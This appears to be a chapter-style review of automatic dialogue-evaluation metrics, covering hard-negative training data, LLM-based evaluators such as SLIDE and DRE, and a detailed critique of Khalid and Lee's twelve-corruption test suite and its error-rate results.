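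DailyDialog++ also reports DEB's scores on three other datasets: 82.7% on Twitter conversations, 78.6% on PersonaChat and 62.7% on Holl-E, a collection of conversations about movies. The negatives in these tests were random replies, so the tests measure how well DEB's ability to reject random replies transfers, but not whether its resistance to written negatives does. The Holl-E result fits the topic-matching account, since a random reply from another Holl-E conversation is also about movies. The low score may also have another cause: people made the good replies in Holl-E by copying and adapting passages from a background document, and DEB's training included few replies of that kind.

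Comparing the metric with human ratings of chatbots' replies avoids the problem of shared writers. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,500 ratings, most of them for replies from neural chatbots. Adding written negatives to the training raised the metric's Pearson correlation with the ratings from 0.30 to 0.35. So the training also helped on real replies, but this gain is much less impressive than the 13-point gain in accuracy on the written negatives.

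They also tested a version trained on good replies with small faults, made by swapping names, pronouns and numbers or by negating a sentence. On the written negatives, it was no better than the version trained with random negatives alone (77.2%). Compared with the version trained on written negatives, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was slightly lower (0.32) and its Spearman correlation slightly higher (0.39 against 0.37). Gupta and colleagues suggest that real chatbots produce more contradictions and factual slips than the annotators did. If so, the metric that is most accurate on DailyDialog++ may not be the best at scoring chatbots.

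### Programs that write hard negatives

Writing negative examples by hand is slow and expensive, so Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of generating them automatically. The first, mask-and-fill, blanks out at least two parts of a reply or an earlier turn and has a language model fill the gaps using a different conversation as context, so the new words fit the wrong conversation. For example, when a hotel asks whether a guest enjoyed their stay, the result is a garbled sentence about enjoying "the marriage". To avoid making a good reply by accident, the program bars the original words from the blanks and makes closely related words much less likely.

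The second method generates a new reply with a language model trained to build replies from a context and a few keywords. The program gives the model keywords from the right context but pairs them with the wrong conversation. When the right context included a question about how long it took to get a license, the model produced "We will bring our license and documents." In the Key-sem version, the program replaces about half the keywords with related words, so that the reply can share an idea with the right context without repeating its words.

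Metrics trained on mask-and-fill and Key-sem negatives scored 87.5% and 87.0% on the written negatives, a few points below metrics trained on the written negatives themselves. But Key-sem training gave the highest correlation with human ratings (0.38), ahead of written negatives (0.35) and mask-and-fill (0.34). Gupta and colleagues think people find it hard to make mistakes in the same proportions as chatbots, especially the mistake of replying as the wrong speaker. All the metrics they examined also gave low scores to some good but indirect replies, such as "It is supposed to rain this week" as a hesitant answer to a concert invitation.

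Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Negative Samples by Manipulating Golden Responses*, edit the original reply more selectively. For each word *x*, their program hides the word and has a language model estimate how probable it is, once with the context *c* and once with only the rest of the reply, *r*:

*score*(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | *c*, *r*) − log *P*(*x* | *r*)

A high score means the word depends on the conversation. The program replaces every word that scores above 0.5, which (with natural logarithms) means the context makes the word at least 1.65 times as likely. The language model then generates the replacements without the context. This changed 27% of the words in an average reply. For example, "What's wrong with heading out with Mark for vacation?" became "What's wrong? Go out with Mark for dinner."

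A BERT metric trained with one such negative and one random negative per context had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of chatbot replies to DailyDialog contexts, compared with 0.49 when trained with two random negatives. On PersonaChat the correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the metric was trained only on DailyDialog, so the benefit seems to extend to new conversations. Replacing randomly chosen words instead of those picked by the scoring formula gave correlations of 0.54 on DailyDialog and 0.57 on PersonaChat. The formula therefore helped little on DailyDialog and more on PersonaChat, but Park and colleagues ran each version with only one random seed, so small differences may be noise.

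Shuffling the words of good replies, by contrast, produced negatives that didn't help. The correlation on DailyDialog was 0.46, slightly lower than with random negatives alone. Chatbots rarely produce jumbled sentences, so training a metric to spot them is probably of little use, even if it improves the metric's result on a word-order test.

Some of the edited replies aren't bad. People gave them an average of 2.51 out of 5, between random negatives (1.19) and the original replies (4.65), and the ratings varied widely. One edited reply, a muddled list of relatives in answer to a question about the speaker's family, got 3.25. Training nevertheless labels every edited reply as bad. The trained metric gave nearly every reply a score close to 0 or 1, so it had trouble with replies that people rate 3. ADEM, by contrast, tends to rate everything near the middle.

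Large language models later made hard negatives easy to produce. In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 a few human-written negatives from DailyDialog++ and had it write more for new contexts. They trained networks on GPT-3's negatives to pick the best of six candidate replies, a task close to scoring. When the wrong candidates were human-written negatives, a BERT model trained this way chose the good reply 93.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% after training on random negatives and 95.4% after training on human-written ones. Results were about the same when GPT-3's examples came from a pool of only nine contexts.

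But GPT-3 was imitating the style used in the test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the gains appear when the test negatives resemble the training negatives, and that results with random candidates can fall. On PersonaChat, those results fell from 81.5% to 77.4%.

Recent work on document search gives another reason for caution. In search, a hard negative is a document that looks relevant to a query but doesn't answer it. *Don't Retrieve, Generate* (2025) found that negatives written by language models were so similar to the right document that some may have been correct answers, and that search systems trained on them performed worse than those trained on negatives taken from real documents. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) found that simply mixing generated negatives into the training data made search worse, partly because the system could use signs of a text's origin as a shortcut.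 A dialogue metric trained on human-written good replies and machine-written bad ones could similarly learn to judge replies by whether a human or a machine wrote them.

### Pairing a small metric with a large language model

LLM evaluators don't need to be trained on random negatives, so they should be less likely to learn the shortcut. In *SLIDE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) had several models sort DailyDialog++ replies into good and bad. The small model in the table is a compact variant of BERT that they trained on the dataset's good replies and written negatives.

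| Model | Good replies accepted | Written negatives rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 80.4% | 97.4% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly all the written negatives, while DEB without special training had rejected fewer than half. But GPT-4 also rejected one good reply in five. In one example, a speaker explains when the Dragon Boat Festival falls, and the reply is "I did not hear about that." People gave it 4.70 out of 5, but an evaluator based on GPT-4 gave it 2.25. The small model balanced the two kinds of error better, partly because it had trained on replies by the same annotators.

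LLM evaluators can still give too much credit for staying on topic. In a 2025 competition, programs wrote questions about a text, answered them and graded the answers. According to the *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), the organisers gave the grading programs answers that matched the text closely but had almost nothing to do with the question. Most of the programs lowered their scores, but the scores stayed well above the near-zero level the organisers wanted.

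SLIDE tries to combine GPT-4's strictness with the small model's tolerance. The small model measures the distance *d* between the reply and the context, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and estimates the probability *p* that the reply is good. Its score is 1 − *d* + *p*. If this is at least 0.5, SLIDE uses it alone. If it is lower, SLIDE uses the LLM's score when that is also below 0.5, and otherwise averages the two. The rule mixes two scales, since a reply with a distance of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 gets 1.7, while the LLM's scale stops at 1. A bad reply that the small model scores highly also keeps that score, even if GPT-4 would have scored it low.

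On 600 rated DailyDialog++ replies, the combination had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with human ratings, compared with 0.73 for the small model and 0.71 for GPT-4. On Topical-Chat, its correlation was 0.71, lower than that of either model alone (0.74 and 0.75). Zhao and colleagues note that GPT-4 had written the replies for that dataset, which may have given it an advantage as a judge.

Their successor to SLIDE lets the two models interact. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DRE*, put the small model's results into the LLM's prompt, along with how accurate each model tends to be. The LLM gives a score and says how much the small model influenced it. DRE then multiplies the LLM's score by the small model's, so a reply the small model likes moves up. (The text says that the influence rating enters this multiplication too, but the final equation leaves it out.)

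DRE helped better LLMs less. On DailyDialog++, it raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.45 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5, from 0.67 to 0.75 for Claude 3 Haiku, and from 0.67 to 0.70 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The small model alone reached 0.73, so adding DeepSeek-R1 slightly lowered the correlation, as did adding Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5. On these replies, most of DRE's success seems to come from the small model and its training on the same dataset.

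To test whether that training carries over to other datasets, Zhao and colleagues ran DRE on PersonaChat and Topical-Chat with a small model trained only on DailyDialog++. The small model still helped. With Qwen2.5 on PersonaChat, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.64, compared with 0.69 when the small model had trained on PersonaChat itself. This is a limited test, though, because GPT-4 wrote the PersonaChat negatives from a prompt that repeats the DailyDialog++ instructions almost word for word, including the acrobatics example.

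Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Emphasising Structured Information* that metrics trained on hard negatives stay fragile when the negatives come from a different source, but their test has the same limit. On PersonaChat, DEB's correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when the sample included random negatives and 0.35 when it included GPT-4's negatives. The correlation barely fell, but GPT-4's negatives also followed the DailyDialog++ method, so the result is little evidence of how DEB handles other kinds of bad replies, such as those with a wrong name or a contradiction.

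## The Khalid and Lee test suite: twelve ways to corrupt a reply

People had to write and check every hard negative in DailyDialog++, and when a metric accepts one, it can be unclear which fault the metric missed. In 2022 Khalid and Lee automated the work with a program that corrupts a reply in twelve ways. Each corruption targets one aspect of a good reply, such as correct names or natural word choice, so the results should show which kinds of error a metric misses. Khalid and Lee chose these aspects because chatbots of the time often gave inconsistent, repetitive, unnatural or bland replies.

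Software engineers have long tested programs this way, one behaviour at a time. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the practice to language models with a tool called CheckList. In one of their user studies, people with the tool wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList's main types of test include invariance tests, where a change should leave the model's output the same, and directional tests, where a change should move the output in a certain way (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023). Khalid and Lee's suite contains both types. Eight corruptions should lower the score, two should leave it about the same, and two should not raise it.

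The program starts from part of a real conversation, *x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ₊₁, with one speaker's turns labelled *x* and the other's *y*. The last turn, *x*ᵢ₊₁, is the original reply. The program alters or replaces only this turn, so the metric scores both versions in the same context. Khalid and Lee ran it on DailyDialog, PersonaChat, Reddit threads and MultiWOZ, which contains conversations with a practical goal, such as booking a hotel.

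The table gives one of their examples for each corruption, some of them shortened.

| Corruption | Original reply | Corrupted reply | The score should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The craftsmanship is excellent. | I'm Rose Teller. I think I've seen you somewhere before? | fall |
| Pronouns | Don't take that tone with me! I saw you hit your brother. | Don't take that tone with you! we saw me hit your brother. | fall |
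| Named entities | That bus goes all the way to LA? | That bus goes all the way to Chilin? | fall |
| Contradiction | No. He had a mask on. | I did not see a man come in with a gun. | fall |
| Speaker sensitiveness | that sounds very nice, yes. | i am 5ft and 6in tall … that sounds very nice, yes. | fall |
| Co-reference | i bet you would like pedro he is sweet | i bet you would like pedro pedro is sweet | stay about the same |
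| Repetition | dogs give me bad allergies. | dogs give me bad allergies bad allergies bad allergies. | fall |
| Unnatural paraphrase | Let me buy you lunch today to pay you back. | allow me purchase you luncheon today to give you back. | fall |
| Natural paraphrase | awesome! what is second life? never heard of it | What is Second Life? Never heard of it! | stay about the same |
| Vocabulary diversity | bacon is good. | bacon is well. | not rise |
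| Entrainment | does your mom play any music at her restaurant? | does your mom play any euphony at her restaurant? | not rise |
| Dullness | Yes, but I am out of food and milk. | I don't have a good answer to that. | fall |

### Coherence

Khalid and Lee's entailment corruption replaces the whole reply, either with a random turn from another conversation or with a later turn from the same one. In the example, two people are admiring a Taiwanese puppet doll when one of them suddenly introduces herself as Rose Teller. The corruption has little to do with entailment in logic, where one statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

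A later turn is harder to reject because it usually stays on the subject, but it may also be a good reply. If someone asks how a holiday went, the traveller might say that Crete was lovely and, a turn later, that the food was wonderful. Either remark would answer the question. But many later turns come from the other speaker, and these are more likely to be wrong. In another of Khalid and Lee's examples, one speaker asks, "When shall we go?" The original reply is "What about six?" and the corrupted one is "OK. Let's make it." This looks like the asker's next line and makes little sense as an answer.

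Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, object that researchers who construct bad replies automatically do not check that the replies are bad. Their results suggest that replies from the same conversation are bad often enough to be useful as bad examples. They trained a BERT model to pick a suitable reply from several candidates. Its top choice was suitable 48.8% of the time when all the bad examples in its training came from other conversations, and 50.6% when half came from the same conversation. If many of those replies had been good, labelling them as bad would probably have made the model worse. Bad examples that people had checked raised the figure to 62.8%, but these were also real chatbot replies, like the candidates in the test, so the checking may not explain the whole gain.

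It is also unclear which turns the program used as replacements. Khalid and Lee's formula includes only later turns. But Zhang and colleagues, who reused seven of the corruptions to test LLM evaluators, write that the replacement comes from other dialogues or the "dialogue history". That would normally mean an earlier turn, so the speaker would repeat something already said.

The pronoun corruption swaps "he" or "she" with "it" or "they", singular with plural, and the first person with the second or third. In the example, someone is scolding a boy called Harry, and the swaps make the speaker the one who hit the brother. A metric that takes the conversation into account should lower the score for this, but the score could also drop because "Don't take that tone with you" is bad English in any conversation. Khalid and Lee describe no step that makes verbs agree with the new pronouns, so "she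 is" could become "they is". Other swaps may do no harm, since "We'd love to come" is often as good a reply as "I'd love to come."

The program replaces a named entity with another of the same type, such as one city with another, or with one of a different type, such as a person with a company. The speaker in the example has asked for a bus to downtown LA, so it makes no sense to ask whether the bus goes to "Chilin". But the program also replaces names that appear nowhere else in the conversation, and changing "I grew up in Boston" to "I grew up in Denver" may do no harm. Gupta and colleagues warn that small edits in general can produce a supposedly bad reply that is actually fine. Swapping between types is more likely to make the reply bad, since "I grew up in Microsoft" is wrong in almost any context.

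For the contradiction corruption, the program can negate the verbs in the reply, swap a name that occurs at least twice in the conversation, or replace a reference to someone with a random name of the same type. Requiring the name to occur twice avoids the Boston problem, because the context then usually makes clear who or what the speaker means. But swapping names overlaps with the named-entity corruption. "LA" occurs once in the question about the bus and once in the reply, so if the count includes the reply, swapping it would qualify as both corruptions. A metric's results on the two are therefore not fully separate evidence.

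To negate a verb, the program adds "not" after an auxiliary such as "is" or "can", or puts "did not" or "does not" before the main verb. The negated reply contradicts the context only if the context already implies the opposite. "I do not like tea" is as coherent an answer to "Do you like tea?" as "I like tea".

Khalid and Lee's own example avoids this difficulty only because it departs from their rule. A witness to a bank robbery has said that a man came in with a gun, and the other speaker asks whether the witness saw the man's face. The original reply is "No. He had a mask on." Negating it would give "He did not have a mask on", which sits oddly with the "No" but contradicts nothing the witness said earlier. The corrupted reply instead negates the witness's earlier statement about the man with the gun. This is a real contradiction, but the reply also fails to answer the question and repeats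 most of an earlier turn, so a metric could reject it without detecting the contradiction. The program may do more than the paper describes, so the example could still be typical of the test.

Speaker sensitiveness concerns who said what. The program looks for a turn with a question mark, takes the other speaker's answer and puts it in front of the original reply:

*x*′ᵢ₊₁ = [*y*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ₊₁]

In the example, someone who is 5 feet tall asks about the other speaker, who claims to be 5 feet 6 inches and 220 pounds of muscle. The corrupted reply repeats this answer word for word, then adds "that sounds very nice, yes." Khalid and Lee wanted an unnatural redundancy, in which a speaker repeats an answer instead of acknowledging it. They also introduced a contradiction, because the first speaker now has two heights. The reply also grows from 5 words to 19, so a metric that tends to give longer or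 shorter replies higher scores could react to the length alone. Khalid and Lee call this corruption very simplistic, but it nearly always makes the reply worse.

The co-reference corruption is the only one in this group that should leave the score unchanged. Co-reference means that two expressions, such as "Pedro" and "he", refer to the same person or thing. The program uses a trained model to find these expressions and replaces one with another. If the model makes no mistakes, the reply keeps its meaning.

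But a reply can keep its meaning and still get worse. In the example, a speaker's remark about a pet dog becomes "i bet you would like pedro pedro is sweet". Even with a full stop between the two names, the pronoun would be more natural than the repeated name. *Semantic Relations Cause Interference in Spoken Language Comprehension* describes a "repeated name penalty", in which people read a repeated name more slowly than a pronoun when it refers to the most prominent thing in the text. A sound metric might therefore lower the score a little, and Khalid and Lee would count this as an error if the drop exceeded their threshold.

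### Naturalness

The repetition corruption picks random words, leaving out very common ones such as "the", or phrases such as "bad allergies", and repeats them several times. It is one of the least ambiguous corruptions in the suite, since almost nobody would write "bad allergies bad allergies bad allergies". A single repeat can be normal English, as in "a long, long way", but this should be rare. The test does conflict with the co-reference example, because a metric that lowers the score for any doubled word would correctly penalize the repeated "bad allergies" but also wrongly penalize "pedro pedro", even though a reader would probably find both replies clumsy.

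To make an unnatural paraphrase, the program replaces randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet, the dictionary database that Sai and colleagues used in their ADEM test. It ranks the synonyms by how close their embeddings are to the original word's and picks from the closest few. For a quarter of the words, it uses the synonyms that people are least likely to choose. Khalid and Lee wanted the replies to sound odd but remain grammatical. In their example, "luncheon" is only stiff, but "allow me purchase" is missing a "to", and "give you back" no longer means "repay you". A metric may therefore lower its score because of the bad grammar or changed meaning rather than the odd wording.

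Two more corruptions swap synonyms, but in opposite directions. Entrainment is the tendency of speakers to adopt each other's words. The program disturbs it by replacing a word in the reply that both speakers have used with a synonym that may be new to the conversation. In the example, both speakers have been talking about music when one asks whether the other's mother plays any "euphony" at her restaurant.

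For vocabulary diversity, the program instead looks for a word in the reply that has a synonym elsewhere in the conversation, and uses that synonym. "Bacon is good" becomes "bacon is well" because the same speaker had earlier said "i do as well". There "well" meant "too", but the rule asks only whether WordNet lists the two words as synonyms in some sense. (In their account of the required scores, Khalid and Lee write "entertainment" where they evidently mean entrainment.)

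Requiring only that the score not rise is reasonable for a good synonym but too lenient for a bad one. "Euphony" is at least as odd in its sentence as "luncheon" is in its own, yet a metric that gives the original and altered replies the same score passes the entrainment test and fails the unnatural-paraphrase test. A low error rate on either lenient test may therefore mean that a metric can't distinguish the original word from its replacement.

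The natural paraphrases, by contrast, change too little. Khalid and Lee produce them with T5, a language model that turns one text into another, after training it on *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Some pairs mean the same thing, such as a sentence about a team's tour of Australia "in 1953" and a version that moves the date to the front. Others don't, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The pairs are useful for teaching a model that word order matters. But a model that learns to paraphrase from them is unlikely to learn to use new words, and if its training includes the pairs with different meanings, it may even learn to change what a sentence means. Khalid and Lee don't say which pairs they used.

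Their example of a T5 paraphrase drops the word "awesome!" and otherwise changes only capitals and punctuation. All eight of its words occur in the original reply, whereas the good paraphrase of Ben's reply about the car shared only 12% of its words with the original. Even a metric that only counted shared words would give the T5 paraphrase nearly full marks. The test can expose a metric whose scores change too much after trivial edits, but it reveals little about how the metric would score a reply that said the same thing in different words. Dropping "awesome!" also changes the reply slightly, because it removes the speaker's enthusiasm for a game that the other person loves.

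### Interestingness

The last corruption makes the reply dull. The program can replace it with a stock phrase, a stock answer if the context ends with a question, or something the same speaker said earlier (any turn from *x*₁ to *x*ᵢ). In the example, one speaker is about to go to the grocery store, and the other asks, "Don't you hate fighting the crowds on the weekends?" The original reply explains that the speaker is going because there is no food or milk left, while the corrupted reply is only "I don't have a good answer to that".

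A stock answer is usually less interesting than the original, but it may still be appropriate. How far its score should fall depends on what the metric is meant to measure, and a metric of relevance alone could reasonably lower it only a little. A repeated turn may have been lively the first time, but it is a bad reply now because the speaker has already said it and it probably doesn't answer the latest remark. An error rate for dullness that combines these methods can't show whether a metric fails to penalize bland replies, repeated ones or both.

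### How many of the corruptions work

Khalid and Lee checked 250 corrupted conversations by hand, drawn from all twelve kinds of corruption, and judged that the program had worked in 84% of them, which leaves about 40 failures. They call for a more detailed study of this noise. If the 250 were a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 79% to 88%. They also don't give a separate rate for each kind of corruption. If they spread the check evenly, each kind had only about 21 items, too few for a precise rate.

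The effect on a metric's error rate depends on how the program failed. Suppose a pronoun swap leaves a reply as good as before. A perfect metric would give both versions the same score, which would count as an error because the test requires a lower score for the corrupted reply. If all the failures were like this, a perfect metric would have an error rate of about 16% on corruptions with an average number of failures. A crude metric that lowered its score after every edit would have an error rate of zero on the same items. Other failures matter less, such as when the program meant to create a contradiction but produced nonsense. A perfect metric would still lower its score and pass.

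The average may also hide large differences between corruptions. A speaker-sensitiveness item is very unlikely to be faulty once the program has found a real question and answer. Negation probably produces many acceptable replies like the one about tea. If a third of the contradiction items were acceptable replies, a perfect metric would have an error rate of about 33% on the contradiction test, even with an overall success rate of 84%.

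Khalid and Lee do not define a successful corruption. They may have checked that the program followed its rule, or that the reply became worse. "Bacon is well" follows the rule for vocabulary diversity, but its success depends on whether the aim was just to use an unusual word or to use one in a grammatical sentence. Sai and colleagues settled this kind of question for some of their ADEM edits by collecting human ratings of the edited replies. Khalid and Lee collected none, so the required scores depend on their own expectations.

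### Right score, wrong reason

Even a corruption that makes the reply worse may not test the flaw it is named after. Pronoun swaps and unnatural paraphrases can break grammar, so a metric could do well on both by detecting bad grammar. It could then give a high score to a chatbot that writes fluently but confuses the speakers. This matters more for current chatbots, which rarely make such grammatical mistakes.

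Capital letters could also affect a metric's scores. In the example about Harry, sentences lose their opening capitals when "I saw you" becomes "we saw me" and "Let me buy" becomes "allow me purchase". The natural paraphrase adds capitals to a reply that had none. A metric that gives tidy text higher scores would score the damaged replies lower for the missing capitals alone, and might score the paraphrase higher.

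Scoring both replies again without their context could separate these explanations. If the score falls just as far, the metric is probably responding to the reply's wording rather than to how it fits the conversation. The named-entity example about the bus would suit this check, since "That bus goes all the way to Chilin?" is good English and becomes wrong only after someone has asked about LA.

The faulty items affect every metric, so they are a bigger problem for judging a single error rate than for comparing metrics on the same items. Even a perfect metric might do no better than a 10% or 15% error rate on a corruption that should lower the score. But faulty items alone can't explain a rate of 80% or 90% unless the program fails far more often on that corruption than it does on average.

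## The Khalid and Lee results: which errors each metric missed

Khalid and Lee tested metrics trained in very different ways, and the metrics missed very different errors. DialogRPT, which was trained on Reddit, almost never lowered its score when a speaker repeated the other person's answer. A metric built on a language model almost always did, but it usually failed to lower its score for dull replies. The metrics date from 2020 and 2021 and use much smaller networks than current LLM evaluators, so the figures are now of historical interest.

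### How the metrics learned to score

DialogRPT is a set of five networks. Three learned from pairs of human comments on the same Reddit post. One predicts which comment got more direct replies, another which got a longer follow-up thread, and the third which got a better balance of upvotes and downvotes. Gao and colleagues paired only comments written within an hour of each other, because early comments attract more attention whatever their quality. The fourth network learned to tell a real reply from a random comment, and the fifth to tell a human reply from a chatbot's. The training used 133 million pairs in all.

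These networks can score the same reply differently. When someone writes "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the network for thread length gives the reply "Me too!" 0.04, and the one for votes gives it 0.17. The network trained on random comments gives it 0.63, according to that network's documentation, Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT-human-vs-rand*. Khalid and Lee don't say which network or combination they used.

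Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, built a separate metric for each of several qualities. The one for coherence, which Khalid and Lee call Pang-C, uses GPT-2, a language model that estimates how probable each next word is. Its raw score is the average log-probability of the words in the reply:

*score* = (1/*T*) Σ log *P*(*r*ₜ | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

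Here *q* is the context, *rₜ* is the *t*-th word of the reply, and *T* is the number of words in the reply. A reply scores highly if GPT-2 assigns its words a high probability at that point in the conversation. Pang-F, which measures fluency, uses the same formula without *q*. Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on DailyDialog, and rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1.

Pang-L measures logical consistency with a network trained to detect when one sentence contradicts another. It averages the probabilities that the reply contradicts each of the same speaker's earlier turns, then subtracts that average from 1. It does not use the other speaker's turns.

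The last metric is for conversations with a practical goal. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had people rate from 1 to 5 how satisfied the user would be at each point in a conversation, then trained networks to predict those ratings.

### The error rates

Khalid and Lee used 100 altered replies for each corruption and dataset. The table gives the error rates on DailyDialog for DialogRPT and the Pang metrics, and on MultiWOZ for one version of the satisfaction predictor. Khalid and Lee tested Pang-L only on coherence and dullness, and Pang-F only on naturalness.

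| Corruption | The score should | DialogRPT | Pang-C | Pang-L | Pang-F | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | fall | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.45 | – | 0.98 |
| Pronouns | fall | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.75 | – | 1.00 |
| Named entities | fall | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.72 | – | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | fall | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.32 | – | 0.97 |
| Speaker sensitiveness | fall | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.74 | – | 1.00 |
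| Co-reference | stay about the same | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.23 | – | 0.01 |
| Dullness | fall | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.98 |
| Repetition | fall | 0.86 | 0.02 | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Unnatural paraphrase | fall | 0.42 | 0.00 | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Natural paraphrase | stay about the same | 0.44 | 0.87 | – | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Vocabulary diversity | not rise | 0.14 | 0.00 | – | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Entrainment | not rise | 0.62 | 0.46 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

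When the score should fall, a metric that scored at random would be wrong about half the time, or more often if it produced ties, so DialogRPT's 0.48 on dullness is no better than guessing. A rate near 1 can mean the metric scored the damaged reply higher or that its score hardly moved, and the table doesn't show which. With 100 items, chance can shift a rate by up to about 10 points, so Pang-C's 0.26 on contradiction is not clearly better than Pang-L's 0.32.

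### Why DialogRPT and Pang-C miss different faults

In tests by Gao and colleagues, DialogRPT's networks for votes and replies picked the real reply over a random one in only 51% to 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. DialogRPT as a whole had an error rate of 13% in Khalid and Lee's entailment test on Reddit, which swaps in a turn from elsewhere. The network trained on random comments must therefore have had a large influence on the scores.

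That would explain the 0.98 on speaker sensitiveness, where the corrupted reply begins with a copy of the other speaker's answer. The copied words are bound to be on topic, unlike most random comments. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models* that this network gives a high score to a turn copied from the context, although it is generally a poor reply. But in the same paper, another DialogRPT network, trained to spot chatbot replies, scored the human reply above a copied turn 97.7% of the time.

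Length may also have contributed, since the copied answer makes the reply longer. A baseline that used only length picked the Reddit comment with more direct replies in 59.5% of pairs. Vasselli and colleagues later raised DialogRPT's scores with another uninformative addition, putting "teacher:" in front of a reply.

Khalid and Lee conclude that DialogRPT favours repetition in general, but their figures support this much better for copied answers than for repeated words. Averaged over the three datasets, DialogRPT scored the reply with the copied answer higher in roughly three-quarters of cases. When the program repeated words within the reply, 57% of the pairs were ties, and only about a third of the damaged replies scored higher, though this was about three times as many as scored lower. Repetition such as "bad allergies bad allergies bad allergies" is rare on Reddit, and Gao and colleagues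 mention excessive repetition only as a kind of bad example that someone could add to the training.

The high error rates on contradictions and wrong names also fit this training, because a network can reject random comments without checking whether one "not" or one name agrees with the conversation. DialogRPT could also score an irrelevant reply above a relevant one if it was on the right subject. After "When shall we go?", it gave "What about six?" 0.05 and "OK. Let's make it" 0.43.

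Pang-C has nearly the opposite strengths because it scores a reply by the average probability of its words. Doubled phrases, mismatched pronouns and words like "luncheon" are improbable, so they lower the average. A stock phrase such as "I don't know" is probable after almost anything, which explains its 0.78 on dullness. A natural paraphrase that only changes the capitals and punctuation can change the probabilities enough to count as an error, as happened in 87% of cases.

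Pang-C's 0.01 on speaker sensitiveness is harder to explain. People in DailyDialog seldom repeat the previous turn word for word, so GPT-2 would have learned to give such repetition a low probability. But once a language model is partway through a copied passage, it usually gives the rest a high probability, which should have raised the average.

Both metrics did best on the kind of data they were trained on, though the difference was small for DialogRPT. Its average error rate over the twelve corruptions was 52% on Reddit, 56% on DailyDialog and 58% on PersonaChat. For Pang-C, the average was 29% on DailyDialog and 38% on the other two. The largest change was in co-reference, where Pang-C's error rate rose from 3% on DailyDialog to 58% on Reddit and 74% on PersonaChat.

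### Pang-F's reversed results

Pang-F did worse than a metric that ignored fluency. On vocabulary diversity, where it passed if the score did not rise, its error rate was 0.88, so swapping in a doubtful synonym nearly always raised the score. None of the unnatural paraphrases lowered the score enough to count.

Khalid and Lee attribute this to a mismatch with training, because GPT-2 had learned from whole conversations and Pang-F gives it a single reply. That might make the scores noisy, but noise would give error rates around 0.5 on the tests where the score should fall, not consistently higher scores for the worse text. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.82 that Pang and colleagues found between Pang-F and human ratings of fluency, though that study used chatbot replies to DailyDialog contexts, not edited human replies.

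A sign error is a simpler explanation. Perplexity is high when words are improbable, so it has to be negated to measure fluency. If the test left out the minus sign, Pang-F would have given higher scores to replies with improbable words. This is only a guess from the pattern, but it is plausible enough that the Pang-F column should carry little weight.

### A predictor that nearly always answers 3

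The satisfaction predictor gave almost every conversation the same score, whether or not the program had altered it. It therefore failed nearly every test that required the score to fall and passed nearly every test that required it to stay the same. Its result of 0.01 on co-reference is not evidence that it can identify whom a pronoun such as "he" refers to.

The cause is the training data. Of the 12,553 labelled MultiWOZ turns, 11,141 had a rating of 3, and only 18 had a 1 or a 5. Sun and colleagues repeated turns with the rarer ratings in training to compensate, but this didn't help much. For each of the five ratings, they measured the share of turns with that rating that the predictor got right, then averaged the five shares. A predictor that always answered 3 would score 0.20. The version based on BERT scored 0.256, and one based on an older kind of network scored 0.225.

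Khalid and Lee also tried averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so that small differences would show. On the tests where the score should have fallen, the error rates still stayed between 0.93 and 0.99, even when the program had replaced the whole last turn.

The test may also have been unfair to this metric, which is supposed to measure how well the system has served the user so far. The program always alters a turn by whoever spoke first, and in MultiWOZ that is the user. If Khalid and Lee followed their own notation, they damaged the user's request, which has little bearing on how well the system had served the user up to that point.

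The entrainment row has a different problem. A metric that gives both replies the same score should pass this test. The vocabulary diversity test has the same rule, and the satisfaction predictor's error rate there is 0.01, but on entrainment it is 1.00. Khalid and Lee must have counted equal scores as errors on entrainment, probably because they treated it as a corruption that should lower the score.

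This would also explain why the other metrics did so much worse on entrainment than on vocabulary diversity, although both corruptions replace words with synonyms. On this reading, DialogRPT's 0.62 means that its score did not fall in 62% of cases, which is a much less serious fault than scoring "euphony" above "music" in 62% of cases.

### A threshold that depends on the sample

Khalid and Lee's cut-off for ties comes from a t-test on the scores for human conversations, but they don't say how many conversations they used or which kind of t-test. In the simplest kind, the smallest significant change in the mean is about:

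*δ* = 2*s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of conversations. The cut-off therefore shrinks as the sample grows, although the error rate counts single replies, whose scores don't become any steadier.

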